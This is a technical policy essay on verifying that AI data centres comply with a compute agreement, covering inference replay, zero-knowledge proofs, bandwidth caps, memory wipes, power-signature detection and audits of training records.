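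The operator can make replay exact by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The AI developer DeepSeek published software that does this with its V4 model in April 2026 and describes the loss of performance as minimal. The American AI developer Thinking Machines, which described its method in September 2025, puts the loss at about 5%. On a site with 100,000 chips, 5% is the output of 5,000 chips, so making the arithmetic reproducible could take more computing capacity than the replay itself.

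The *System overview* argues that the prover can avoid even this loss. The software must avoid calculations whose order depends on which processor finishes first. The order then depends only on the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the model is divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the prover can log it as a single number. The replay machine can then imitate the original order of addition, even on a different type of chip. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, using an emulator that he hasn't optimised for speed. His method moves the extra work from the prover's chips to the replay machine, which is worthwhile if the machine repeats only a small sample.

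### How much a small replay server can check

Suppose the replay server has 1% of the site's compute, and each calculation takes ten times as much compute there as it did originally, perhaps because the server has to imitate another type of chip. The server can then repeat 0.1% of the site's work (1% ÷ 10). By the sampling formula, a prover who runs 1,000 forbidden pieces of work has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who runs 3,000 has a 95% chance.

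Whether this is good enough depends on how much computing a piece can contain. The table shows how much forbidden work 3,000 pieces would amount to if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Size of one piece | Chip-hours in 3,000 pieces | Operations in 3,000 pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One minute on 8 chips | 400 | 6 × 10^20 |
| One hour on 8 chips | 24,000 | 3 × 10^22 |
| One hour on 1,000 chips | 3 million | 4 × 10^24 |

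The first amount is too small to need approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The last amount roughly equals their estimate for the whole training of DeepSeek-R1, and is four times their limit. A 0.1% sample is therefore a strong check on a site that answers millions of short requests, but a weak one where a single declared job may occupy a thousand chips for an hour. An agreement would have to cap the size of a piece or make the verifier check large jobs more often than small ones.

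The calculation also assumes that the replay server can detect a forbidden piece when it repeats one. Whether it can depends largely on who controls the server.

### Who owns the replay machine

If the verifier owns the machine that repeats the calculations, the verifier can be sure which program and weights it ran. But the machine then holds the prover's weights, code and customer conversations, and even a very slow leak could reveal a new algorithm or one politician's conversation with a chatbot.

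If the prover owns the machine that repeats the calculations, the prover's secrets are safe, but the verifier sees only commitments to the inputs and outputs. A match shows only that some hidden program gave the same output twice. Both a training job and a chatbot can pass that test, so the verifier would have to rely on outside measurements, such as how much data and computing each piece of work uses.

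The sealed room in the *System overview*, where the two sides' machines check each other, is a compromise. It still exposes the prover's secrets to a machine that the verifier controls.

The verifier also needs fast AI chips to repeat the work of a large model, and it may not trust any that it can buy. The proposed solution is to pair the fast chips with a much simpler device that the verifier does trust. This device gives the chips the recorded inputs but not the recorded answer, then compares their answer with the recorded one. A rigged chip therefore can't just copy the expected answer. A Chinese verifier, for example, could use Nvidia chips to repeat the work without having to trust Nvidia.

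### Proofs instead of replay

A zero-knowledge proof would make the sealed room unnecessary. The prover first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. After the model answers a request, the prover produces a file proving that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce that answer from that request. Anyone can check the file without learning the weights.

Roughly, the prover writes the whole calculation as a very large set of equations. It encodes all the intermediate values so that one wrong step would make a large part of the encoding inconsistent. It must then reveal a few parts of the encoding that it couldn't predict when it committed to the values. If those parts are consistent, the calculation was almost certainly correct. Random masks keep the revealed parts from disclosing anything about the weights.

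The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. In mid-2026, one informal experiment on very small models found that proving where a single token came from took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. Sampling makes this overhead less of an obstacle. If the prover spends 0.1% of its compute on proofs at a million-fold overhead, it can prove one token in a billion. It could then expect to produce about a billion false tokens before the verifier picked one, which is five seconds of output for the site in the storage example.

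A model's next token depends on all the preceding text, and specialists have objected that the proof must cover all of it, which for a text of 10,000 tokens could multiply the computation needed by another 10,000. The prover may be able to avoid this by committing to the intermediate values that the model stores, which would let it prove a single step separately. But those values can also be used to hide data. At about 30 kilobytes for each step of a large model, a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes, compared with only a few gigabytes for a billion tokens.

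In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype, in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

| | FlashProve |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
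| Prover's hardware | One H100, 24 CPU cores and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second |
| Overhead per GPU, compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Preparation | 39 minutes per model, enough for about 16 million requests |

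The difference between the overheads of a million and 72 does not measure a few months' progress. The experiment with small models reproduced the chip's exact rounding, which made it about ten times slower than a version using whole numbers, and fixed overhead is proportionally larger for tiny models. An older system, zkLLM, already had a much lower overhead, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured at 249 to 341 times a plain run on a model with seven billion parameters. FlashProve's main advance is probably that it works on a model of 400 billion parameters with a single GPU.

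The slowdown also depends on the baseline. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses the time a server needs to read a prompt. Chips read many tokens at once but write them one by one, so writing takes longer per token. Cankaya and colleagues assume a writing speed of 2,000 tokens a second, and 110 tokens a second is only about 18 times slower than that, although their figure is for a different model.

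Proofs for random checks already take little computation. Making 3,200 random challenges gives a 96% chance of exposing a prover who misreports 0.1% of its records. If each challenge covers a request of 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce the proofs in about eight hours, and one 24-thread computer could check them in about fifteen. A site with 100,000 chips could do this every day using a negligible share of its computing capacity.

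The prototype's limits are more serious than its cost. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, so the contract in the earlier example would probably not fit. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't promise that the three versions of the design (the paper, the formal protocol and the code) match. This matters because mistakes in earlier proof systems have sometimes let a prover prove false statements without anyone noticing. Anthropic itself describes the prototype as "intermediate progress", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

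FlashProve also proves a slightly different calculation from the one a commercial server performs, because the server uses rounded decimals and the proof uses a whole-number version of the model. As Song points out, the two versions can choose different tokens in a near-tie, and then an honest company can't prove the answer it sent. If the verifier tolerates such mismatches, data could again be hidden in them. The mid-2026 experiment found that a whole-number proof typically left about 0.3 bits of freedom per token, three times the figure for replay.

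Song's own system is meant to remove this mismatch. It leaves the server's software unchanged and checks randomly chosen parts of the real calculation, allowing each a small rounding error. Its default settings are meant to catch companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the calculation wrong. With these settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass, which is far too lenient for a treaty. Lowering that limit to 10% makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. In Song's tests, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

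*Sable* (2026) goes further and proves every bit of the calculation as its own server performs it. The part meant to hide the prover's data does not exist yet, so Sable is currently no use to a prover that must keep its data secret.

Speakers at the May workshop considered real-time proofs for the leading models increasingly plausible in the coming years. A verifier that checks only a sample of requests could use slower proofs, but they would have to cover long requests and match what the servers actually compute. No system yet does both for a large model.

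### What else the chips may have done

Even a flawless proof for every answer would not show what the chips did the rest of the time. Razzaq reports that Anthropic suggests FlashProve could support rules on the pace of AI development by letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. FlashProve can't do this by itself, because it proves only that a given model produced a given answer. Anthropic is more cautious in its own summary, where it says only that such proofs could contribute to a toolkit for checking compliance with these rules.

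Song states that a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did what. A state could produce its declared answers on chips that the verifier doesn't know about and use the declared chips for something else.

More simply, the declared chips could do other work between requests. Suppose a site can generate 200 million tokens a second but its customers want only 120 million on average. A verifier that confirmed all of those tokens would account for only 60% of the site's capacity, leaving the equivalent of 40,000 chips unexplained. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that enough successful checks would show that the cluster had no time for hidden work, but this is true only if the declared work uses nearly all of the site's capacity.

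Even a busy chip usually has spare capacity. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory and typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. The *System overview* therefore proposes simulating how much of each chip's memory, data transfer and arithmetic the declared work would occupy, and comparing this with what the site actually produced. The research behind this proposal is unpublished. Another idea is to fill the spare capacity with harmless calculations that the prover can also prove it ran, but raising a chip's use from half to 99% could slow down answers to customers.

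Taps also reduce the problem, because a hidden job can't send its results out in bulk if the verifier can trace every outgoing byte to a declared calculation. A secretly trained model couldn't serve customers either, because its answers wouldn't match a replay with the approved model. Cankaya and colleagues consider the main remaining risk to be covert work combined with a very narrow channel, and say defending against it requires separate evidence of how busy the chips were. They also leave incoming data unrestricted, so a hidden job could receive instructions freely.

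Replay and proofs are therefore much better at confirming declared work than at ruling out undeclared work. They are probably good enough, or soon will be, to check compliance with a rule that a company may serve only approved models to the public. Their value for checking a ban on secret training depends on how completely the verifier can account for the chips' time.

### What full-scale tests would settle

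Amodo Design is building a pilot on one rack that could show whether taps and replay work together at all. But several of the uncertain numbers can come only from a busy site with real customers.

Whether replay works as a check depends partly on how often honest records fail to replay. At 3,200 challenges a day, a site faces about 1.2 million a year. If one honest record in 10,000 fails, the verifier gets a false alarm about every three days, and the parties will soon ignore the alarms or quarrel over them. If one in a million fails, the verifier gets about one false alarm a year, which the parties could investigate properly. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million consecutive replays without a failure.

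Testers could also measure the share of outgoing traffic that nobody can explain. They could tap every external link of a working site for a few months, then try to regenerate everything that left it. The same test would show whether the taps lose packets at full speed, which matters because a lost packet could make an honest prover fail a challenge.

The time accounts most need testing. At some of the participating sites, a team would secretly run a training job alongside normal service, starting with a large job and repeating the test with smaller ones. The verifiers wouldn't know which sites these were, and would use only commitments, challenges and each site's declared workload. If they could regularly account for 99% of the capacity of a 100,000-chip site, hidden work there could use the equivalent of at most about 1,000 chips. If they couldn't find a job that used a third of the site,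 faster proofs would not help much, and it would be better to work on measuring how busy the chips are.

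## Whether training can be ruled out without reading the developer's code

An agreement to slow AI development could let companies keep serving existing models but not make stronger ones. The verifier would then have to confirm that the companies' chips run inference and do no training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* doubts that verifying this claim would be enough for every agreement, but it is one of the simplest claims a verifier could check.

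Reading the developer's code would be the direct way to check for training, but developers guard their code and could disguise it, and the verifier would have to recognise unpublished training methods. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, also rules out any procedure that correctly identifies training in every possible program. Researchers have therefore looked for physical differences between training and other work.

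Training differs from running a chatbot mainly in how much data the chips have to move and keep. A chatbot's answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes. Each training step produces an update with a number for every weight in the model. At one byte per weight, an update to a model with a trillion weights is a terabyte, or 250 million times the size of the answer. The chips have to share these updates with each other and keep the changed weights for the next step.

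How much a verifier needs to slow training on monitored chips depends on how many chips it doesn't know about. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of AI chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden. If training on the monitored chips ran 65 times slower than normal, they would together provide about as much capacity for secret training as the hidden chips. Slowing the monitored chips further could at most halve the total capacity left for secret training. If only 0.1% of chips were hidden, training on the monitored chips would have to run about 1,000 times slower than normal to reach the same point.

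### Limits on bandwidth

Inference can largely do without the fast network that racks use to exchange training updates, so the verifier could have its cables removed, but this alone would do little to prevent training. Racks could still exchange updates over the ordinary network, which carries customers' requests. On rough estimates, that network carries about one terabyte a second per rack, compared with about four on the fast network, so a trillion-parameter update would get through in about a second.

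The verifier therefore also has to cap the ordinary network. A device on the cable can do this by counting bytes, without reading them. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second per rack, a one-terabyte update takes 100,000 seconds to send, or about 28 hours. If the calculations for one training step take ten seconds, conventional training becomes about 10,000 times slower.

The objection is that some training methods communicate very little. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, trained 20 copies of it in parallel. Each copy took 30 steps before sharing an update, and compression made the update 146 times smaller than it would be at four bytes per parameter. For a trillion-parameter model, the same compression would shrink an update from four terabytes to 27 gigabytes, which would take 46 minutes to send at 10 megabytes a second. If each step took ten seconds, a rack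 would spend 51 minutes on five minutes of training, a slowdown of about ten times.

The result depends heavily on the cap, and proposals differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

| Cap per rack | Time to send a full update | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown with compressed updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 76 hours | About 900 times |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 46 minutes | About 10 times |
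| 125 megabytes a second | 2 hours | 4 minutes | Less than 2 times |

Nobody knows whether these slowdowns would hold for the most advanced models. A large data centre would have to coordinate thousands of copies instead of 20, which might work much less well. Covenant-72B's developers didn't train the same model conventionally for comparison, so the method may have reduced the model's quality. In a smaller controlled test, however, 16 copies of a model with two billion parameters matched conventional training, with updates compressed 16-fold and shared every 50 steps. Better methods could reduce communication further.

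The lowest cap comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which used Google's published token counts to estimate that a rack of about 100 chips takes in 20 kilobytes of text a second. That is an average over all of Google's chips, and a rack that only runs inference would need more. The highest cap comes from Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which estimates that a busy rack could take in 30 to 60 megabytes a second if customers sent many images. Besides slowing training, a cap of 100 kilobytes a second would therefore make image services impractical, and probably also agents that watch a screen.

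Lucid Computing would compensate for its loose cap by giving each rack only enough memory to run the largest permitted model and by using a router to send every incoming request to a random rack. Training a 60-trillion-parameter model, ten times larger than the permitted one, would need the memory of 36 to 71 racks. Those racks would have to exchange intermediate results constantly, over capped links and through a router that would usually send them to the wrong rack.

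Lucid estimates that this would make training at least 350 times slower. A run that takes 10,000 racks four days without the restriction would take about four years with it. The estimate falls to about 140 times if two unproven techniques both work: compressing the intermediate results eightfold without harming the model, and building such a large model with unusually narrow layers, which pass fewer numbers to one another. It falls to as little as 25 times if the operator can choose which racks share a router, so Lucid wants auditors to assign racks to routers and reshuffle them regularly. An AI model produced the underlying analysis, and Lucid has not yet built the design or let anyone attack it.

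The larger problem is that Lucid doesn't claim to prevent the training of models that fit in a single rack. It assumes that training takes eight bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need eight terabytes, and the rack's main memory holds 13.5. By Lucid's figures, one such rack could also perform 10^24 operations in about 40 days without exchanging updates with other racks. Capping traffic between racks therefore couldn't enforce the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would prohibit training above 10^24 operations.

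Reinforcement learning is harder still to restrict this way. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore concludes that limits on communication might hardly slow development at all, because the monitored chips could contribute attempts to training that took place elsewhere. It names three measures, any one of which would probably make this infeasible with current algorithms:

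- accounting for more than 95% of the computation on the monitored chips
- wiping their memory every few minutes
- replaying outputs accurately enough that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data.

When the assessment first appeared, its author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these thresholds, but later became more optimistic about replay and about accounting for what the memory holds. The author also guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that get around such measures, unless AI was already speeding up the research.

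*Beyond Training* (2026) objects more broadly that training with little communication can give each site a computing and bandwidth profile indistinguishable from non-AI work. This is a serious problem when looking for unknown sites, but it matters less at a declared data centre, where the verifier already knows that the racks contain AI chips and can measure each of them directly.

### Memory wipes

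Training results also have to be stored somewhere. If the verifier could regularly erase everything in a rack and allow only approved weights back in, little training progress could ever accumulate there.

The verifier can't simply take the prover's word that the memory is empty. A provable wipe works by filling the memory with something useless:

1. The verifier sends a short random seed. The prover's machines use it to calculate a huge quantity of meaningless data and store it in every available location.
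2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows too little time to calculate the answers afresh. Correct answers show that the data were really in memory, so nothing else was.
3. The prover reloads its software and a model from an approved list.

Random checks of memory work well. A one-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each, but by the usual sampling formula, 60,000 challenges would give a 95% chance of hitting at least one location that the model occupied. All the memory has to be full at the same moment, or the prover could move data between devices during the wipe.

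Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the first experiments. Engineers erased the drive attached to a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and more than 1,900 megabytes of its two gigabytes of memory. They also measured how fast server processors and H200 chips could produce the filler data. From these measurements, they estimate that wiping a tray of Nvidia GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

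The margin against cheating is small. The engineers assume that an answer must arrive within a millisecond, during which their server processor could perform about 41,000 steps of the calculation. Recreating a missing piece of data takes at least 65,536 steps, so a processor 1.6 times as fast would remove the margin. A harder calculation would restore it but lengthen the wipe. The 43-minute figure corrects an earlier version of the results, which left out part of this security requirement.

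Disks are much slower. Writing one terabyte to an ordinary solid-state drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, because the drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. At that rate, a system with 15 terabytes of storage would need about 24 hours. That estimate is extrapolated from one drive, and writing to several drives in parallel could reduce the time.

It is also unclear how much data could survive a wipe. One reading of the results is that a wipe would miss more than 100 terabytes of a rack's storage, mostly spare space inside the drives that ordinary software can't address. Amodo Design expects to reduce the total to less than one gigabyte with a minimal operating system, although it must still work out how to include the drivers for the AI chips. The two figures seem to count different things. Keeping all drives outside the racks would largely avoid the disagreement, and Amodo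 plans to look at data centre designs that do this. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

Even without disks, wipes are too slow to perform every few minutes. The table assumes that each wipe takes 43 minutes and excludes the time to reload the model.

| Working time between wipes | Share of the rack's time lost | Most it could receive at 10 megabytes a second | Most it could receive at 100 kilobytes a second |
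| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | 3% | 864 gigabytes | 8.6 gigabytes |
| 4 hours | 15% | 144 gigabytes | 1.4 gigabytes |
| 1 hour | 42% | 36 gigabytes | 360 megabytes |
| 5 minutes | 90% | 3 gigabytes | 30 megabytes |

With a cap of 10 megabytes a second, a 27-gigabyte update like the one in the Covenant-72B example would get in even between hourly wipes, and wiping that often would take up 42% of the operator's capacity. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, a daily wipe would be enough to keep the update out and would take up 3%. Making wipes effective by tightening the cap therefore loses much less capacity than wiping more often, at least for racks that handle only text. Smaller models would need smaller updates, so neither measure protects against every kind of training.

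### Compartmentalised workloads

Another approach is to limit the size of any single piece of work. Reuter and colleagues argue in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) that inference naturally splits into small, separate pieces but frontier training can't.

The prover first commits to a fixed set of weights and code. It then has to divide all the recorded traffic into pairs, each made up of an input and the output that the fixed program computes from it. The workload is compartmentalised if the input size, output size and compute of every pair stay within agreed limits. The verifier doesn't need to know what the program does. This test could distinguish a chatbot from a training job, which replay on the prover's own machines can't do.

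Inference fits within tight limits on input size and compute. A request of a million tokens, far longer than most, takes up about two megabytes. Developers now train models on 30 to 100 trillion tokens. Even for a model trained on one trillion, a program that reproduced the finished weights from the starting point as a single piece of work would need about two terabytes of input. That is a million times as much input as the long request, and the program would also need at least a million times as much compute.

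Splitting the run into small steps doesn't obviously help. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, which aren't part of the original commitment and so would count as input. For a large current model, the weights and the other data that training carries from step to step total 10 to 20 terabytes. This is at least five million times the size of the two-megabyte request, and compression would have to close nearly all of that gap.

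The argument is persuasive for conventional training of a very large model. Reuter and colleagues also claim that even training algorithms designed to defeat the check could not pass it during a frontier run. It's hard to be sure of this for algorithms that don't exist yet, although the gap is large enough to leave a lot of room for error. The claim also covers only frontier runs. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with a far smaller update, so its steps might come much closer to the limits.

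Two practical conditions matter at least as much. First, the prover must not be free to replace the committed model at will, because each replacement brings in terabytes of new weights that don't count as input. Second, the recorded traffic must include everything that enters or leaves, including through side channels. Work that sends nothing out never appears in an input-output pair, so the verifier still needs independent evidence of what the chips are doing between requests.

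### Power measurement

Electricity use can supply some of that evidence. Simple power meters can't identify a computation, but very fast sensors pick up patterns that even a second-by-second reading would miss. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They ran 17 models, for inference and for three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. The method separated training from everything else with 97% accuracy.

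That method needs examples of forbidden work to learn from, so it might miss a new kind of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a statistical model of permitted work only. The detector raises an alarm whenever the GPU's supply current looks like something else. Its sensor is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a cable and picks up changes in the current through its magnetic field. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training on one H200.

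The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid episodes of training among declared inference and ran the detector continuously. It detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.6%, at 95% confidence. Kimpson didn't test an operator who studied the detector and adapted to it, as a hostile state would.

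During 8.8 hours of permitted work, the detector raised one false alarm. If every chip behaved the same way, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or three a second. But one event is too few to estimate a rate reliably. Kimpson's result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from one alarm every 1.6 hours to one every 350 hours, or about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour at the 100,000-chip site.

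The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once. At Kimpson's rate, chips that aren't training would produce about ten false alarms across the site in three seconds, while a training run on 1,000 chips would produce about 500 alarms. This works only if false alarms on different chips are independent, but a software update or a new type of customer request could easily set off thousands together.

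To respond to individual alarms, the parties would need a far lower false-alarm rate. One false alarm a day across 100,000 chips is one per 2.4 million chip-hours. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 7.2 million chip-hours without a false alarm, or 300 days on 1,000 chips.

The detector's most serious weakness is its reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, so the mistake was obvious. A corrupt recording is much more dangerous. If the operator runs training while the verifier records supposedly permitted work, the detector may classify training as normal. It can then miss hidden training and still raise no alarms on declared work, so the verifier sees no sign of a problem. The verifier would need to make the recording itself, on machines where it had already confirmed by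 other means that only approved inference was running.

Fitting a sensor to every chip would also be a large job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead considers a single meter on the power supply to a whole site. In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange updates, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with them. The paper's detector uses a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves to follow this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The meter needs only two readings a second.

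In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of five-minute windows of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of windows without training. Seven of eight broad ways to disguise the rhythm did little to help the operator. The eighth, making the training steps irregular, hid up to 73% of the windows in its strongest form. Because the verifier can combine evidence from many windows, it still caught 87% of these runs within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Most of the remaining 13% would have escaped however long the verifier watched. In an experiment with a very small model, training with this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result.

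The percentages come from a simulated data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements against which to check their simulation of inference. A meter like this detects a rhythm, so large batches of permitted inference might set it off too. Energy storage could smooth out the rhythm before it reached the meter, and operators may install it anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then have to put a meter between the storage and the chips.

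Bandwidth limits could also make the site-wide meter less reliable, because they would push a cheating operator towards training methods in which racks seldom communicate. The simulations don't cover training in which racks don't work in step. Chips within one rack would probably still do so, so meters on individual racks seem to complement a bandwidth cap better than a single meter for the site.

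### A combined trial

These methods have different gaps, and most of the evidence for them comes from single chips, simulations or calculations. A trial could use all of them together on a group of racks that serve real customers. It needs more than one rack, because a cap on traffic between racks doesn't limit traffic within a rack. Renting 20 full racks would be expensive, but engineers could imitate them with 20 groups of eight chips and scale down the model, the memory and the traffic cap to match.

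Amodo Design and Lucid already have some of the necessary components. Amodo's engineers are working on power analysis, memory wipes and network taps, and Lucid plans to build a trial version of its bandwidth limits for a team of attackers to test over the coming months.

The attackers would know every detail of the defences. On some days they would try to train a model secretly, including by reinforcement learning and with methods that need little communication. On other days the racks would run only inference, and the verifiers wouldn't know which days were which. If the verifiers detected the hidden training on all of sixty training days, that would show that the miss rate was below about 5%. The organisers would also measure how much training the attackers completed before anyone noticed, compared with what the same chips could do without restrictions. They would also measure how much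 capacity the honest operator lost to the restrictions.

If the best attackers trained 65 times more slowly than usual and customers lost less than a tenth of their service, inference-only data centres would look practical for models of that size. If training were only ten times slower, the monitored chips could contribute more than six times as much to a secret training run as the hidden 1.5%. The verifier would then depend on the power sensors to catch the run in progress, and a false-alarm rate estimated from a single alarm would no longer be good enough.

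## Whether a false account of a training run can be detected

An agreement might let developers keep training as long as they stay below a limit or report what they do. The verifier would then have to find out whether a developer's account of its training is true, because detecting that chips are training would only confirm what the developer already admits.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company can defeat essentially any scheme for slowing AI development by misleading auditors about the compute they can see or by doing forbidden work on compute they don't effectively monitor. An account of a single training run can therefore be false in at least five ways.

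| Deception | How the account is false | What might expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden run | A whole run is missing | Traces left on the chips, unexplained chip time |
| Understated compute | The run was longer or larger than reported | Repeating parts of the run, records of chip time |
| Undisclosed data | The model also learned from material missing from the account | Repeating parts of the run |
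| Substituted model | Auditors test a different model from the one in use | A commitment to the weights, checked against the answers users receive |
| Selective records | Every document is genuine, but inconvenient ones are missing | Commitments made during the run, interviews, staff messages |

Substitution is probably the easiest to prevent. The company commits to a model's weights, and the auditors test those weights. If customers' answers come with proofs of inference like those Anthropic is developing, the company can't show auditors one model and sell another. An agreement would have to require proofs for the company's internal use as well, because it may never sell its most capable model.

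Detecting understated compute depends partly on record-keeping. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log each piece of work with its chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They hope to achieve an error of about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors would easily notice a company that still used 66% for this research, but they might not notice one that reported 20% and used 26%.

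### The training record

Training is nearly repeatable. The same starting weights, data, code and random numbers should produce almost the same model. A developer can therefore support its account with a record, also called a training transcript, which contains:

- copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints
- the training data, in the order in which the model saw them
- the code and settings
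- the random seeds, which are short numbers from which the software generates all its random choices.

The developer first gives the auditor a commitment to the whole record. The auditor then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training in between and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The repeated and recorded weights rarely match exactly, because the rounding differences that complicate replay of inference also affect training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide the distance between the two sets of weights by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved ten units and the two versions end up half a unit apart, the error is 5%. The auditor has to set a limit on this error, and raising the limit reduces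 the risk of false accusations but lets small falsifications go undetected.

Repeating all of the training would be far too expensive because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a government would need as much compute for its audits as all AI developers combined. If a record has 1,000 equal segments, repeating ten chosen at random takes 1% of the original compute. This gives a 97% chance of finding a false segment if 30% of the segments are false, but a 1% chance if only one segment is false.

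For a run that used 100,000 chips for 100 days, even 1% of the compute is equal to running all 100,000 chips for another day. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints much closer together. The auditor would then check a much shorter stretch of training, and could repeat the process until the stretch was short enough to check with the compute available. Choi and colleagues haven't tested this.

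Storage is much less of a problem. If each checkpoint of a large model takes up 10 to 20 terabytes, 1,000 of them take up 10 to 20 petabytes. Storing them would cost roughly €180,000 to €360,000 at the hard-drive prices that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for storing network traffic.

### Forged records

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of repeating segments of a training run as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who had copied the finished weights wouldn't have the record of how the owner made them, and inventing a convincing record was supposed to take at least as much computation as training the model.

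Researchers soon found ways to forge a proof with less computation, some using convenient starting weights and others using artificial or specially ordered training data. All seven of the scheme's inventors co-wrote a critique of it with Fang, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

A developer trying to deceive a treaty verifier is a more capable forger than a model thief, because it has the true training record to work from. It may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training.

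The main defence has been to take choices away from the developer. Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from hashes of all the training data, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes both unpredictably. To invent a second dataset that leads to the same finished model, a forger would have to choose the data before knowing the starting weights or the order. Choi and colleagues think such a forgery is extremely hard, but they haven't proved it.

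### Connecting the record to the chips

A perfect record of one training run doesn't show whether there was another. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to detect other runs. At random moments, each chip's firmware would copy the model weights held in its memory and store a commitment to that copy. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the commitments. For each commitment, the developer would have to produce a training record that leads to the copied weights.

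This also makes it harder for a developer to record only some of its runs. An inspector can't tell from one fragment of a model whether it came from a small experiment or a huge run. The developer therefore has to keep records of all its runs, and a missing record is suspicious in itself.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample. Suppose a forbidden run uses N of a developer's C chips for t days, and each chip saves f copies a day on average. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is

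q = (N / C) × (1 − e^(−f × t))

To have a probability p of finding at least one such chip, the inspectors need to check

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips in each period of t days. (This simplified version assumes that inspectors check once for each period as long as the run.)

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 operations. Shavit assumes an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, its full speed, so a run at that limit takes 386 chips for 30 days. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is 0.39% of them. If each chip in the run stored a copy every ten days on average, 95% of them would hold at least one, so q is 0.37%. To have a 90% chance of finding a chip that holds a copy, inspectors would have to check about 630 chips a month, or 7,600 a year.

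Shavit's own figures, also for a 90% chance, show how quickly the work falls as the runs get larger.

| Size of forbidden run (operations) | Chips to check a year, out of 100,000 | Chips to check a year, out of 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3, from 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM, from 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 10^25 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

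The method reliably detects only runs that reach twice the limit, because a copy saved before a run passes the limit does not show that the run exceeded it. A verifier can allow for this by testing against half the limit.

Shavit guesses that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, enforcing the draft treaty's limit across ten million chips would take about 760 inspectors, nearly three times the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That would be expensive but not unreasonable for a treaty between major powers.

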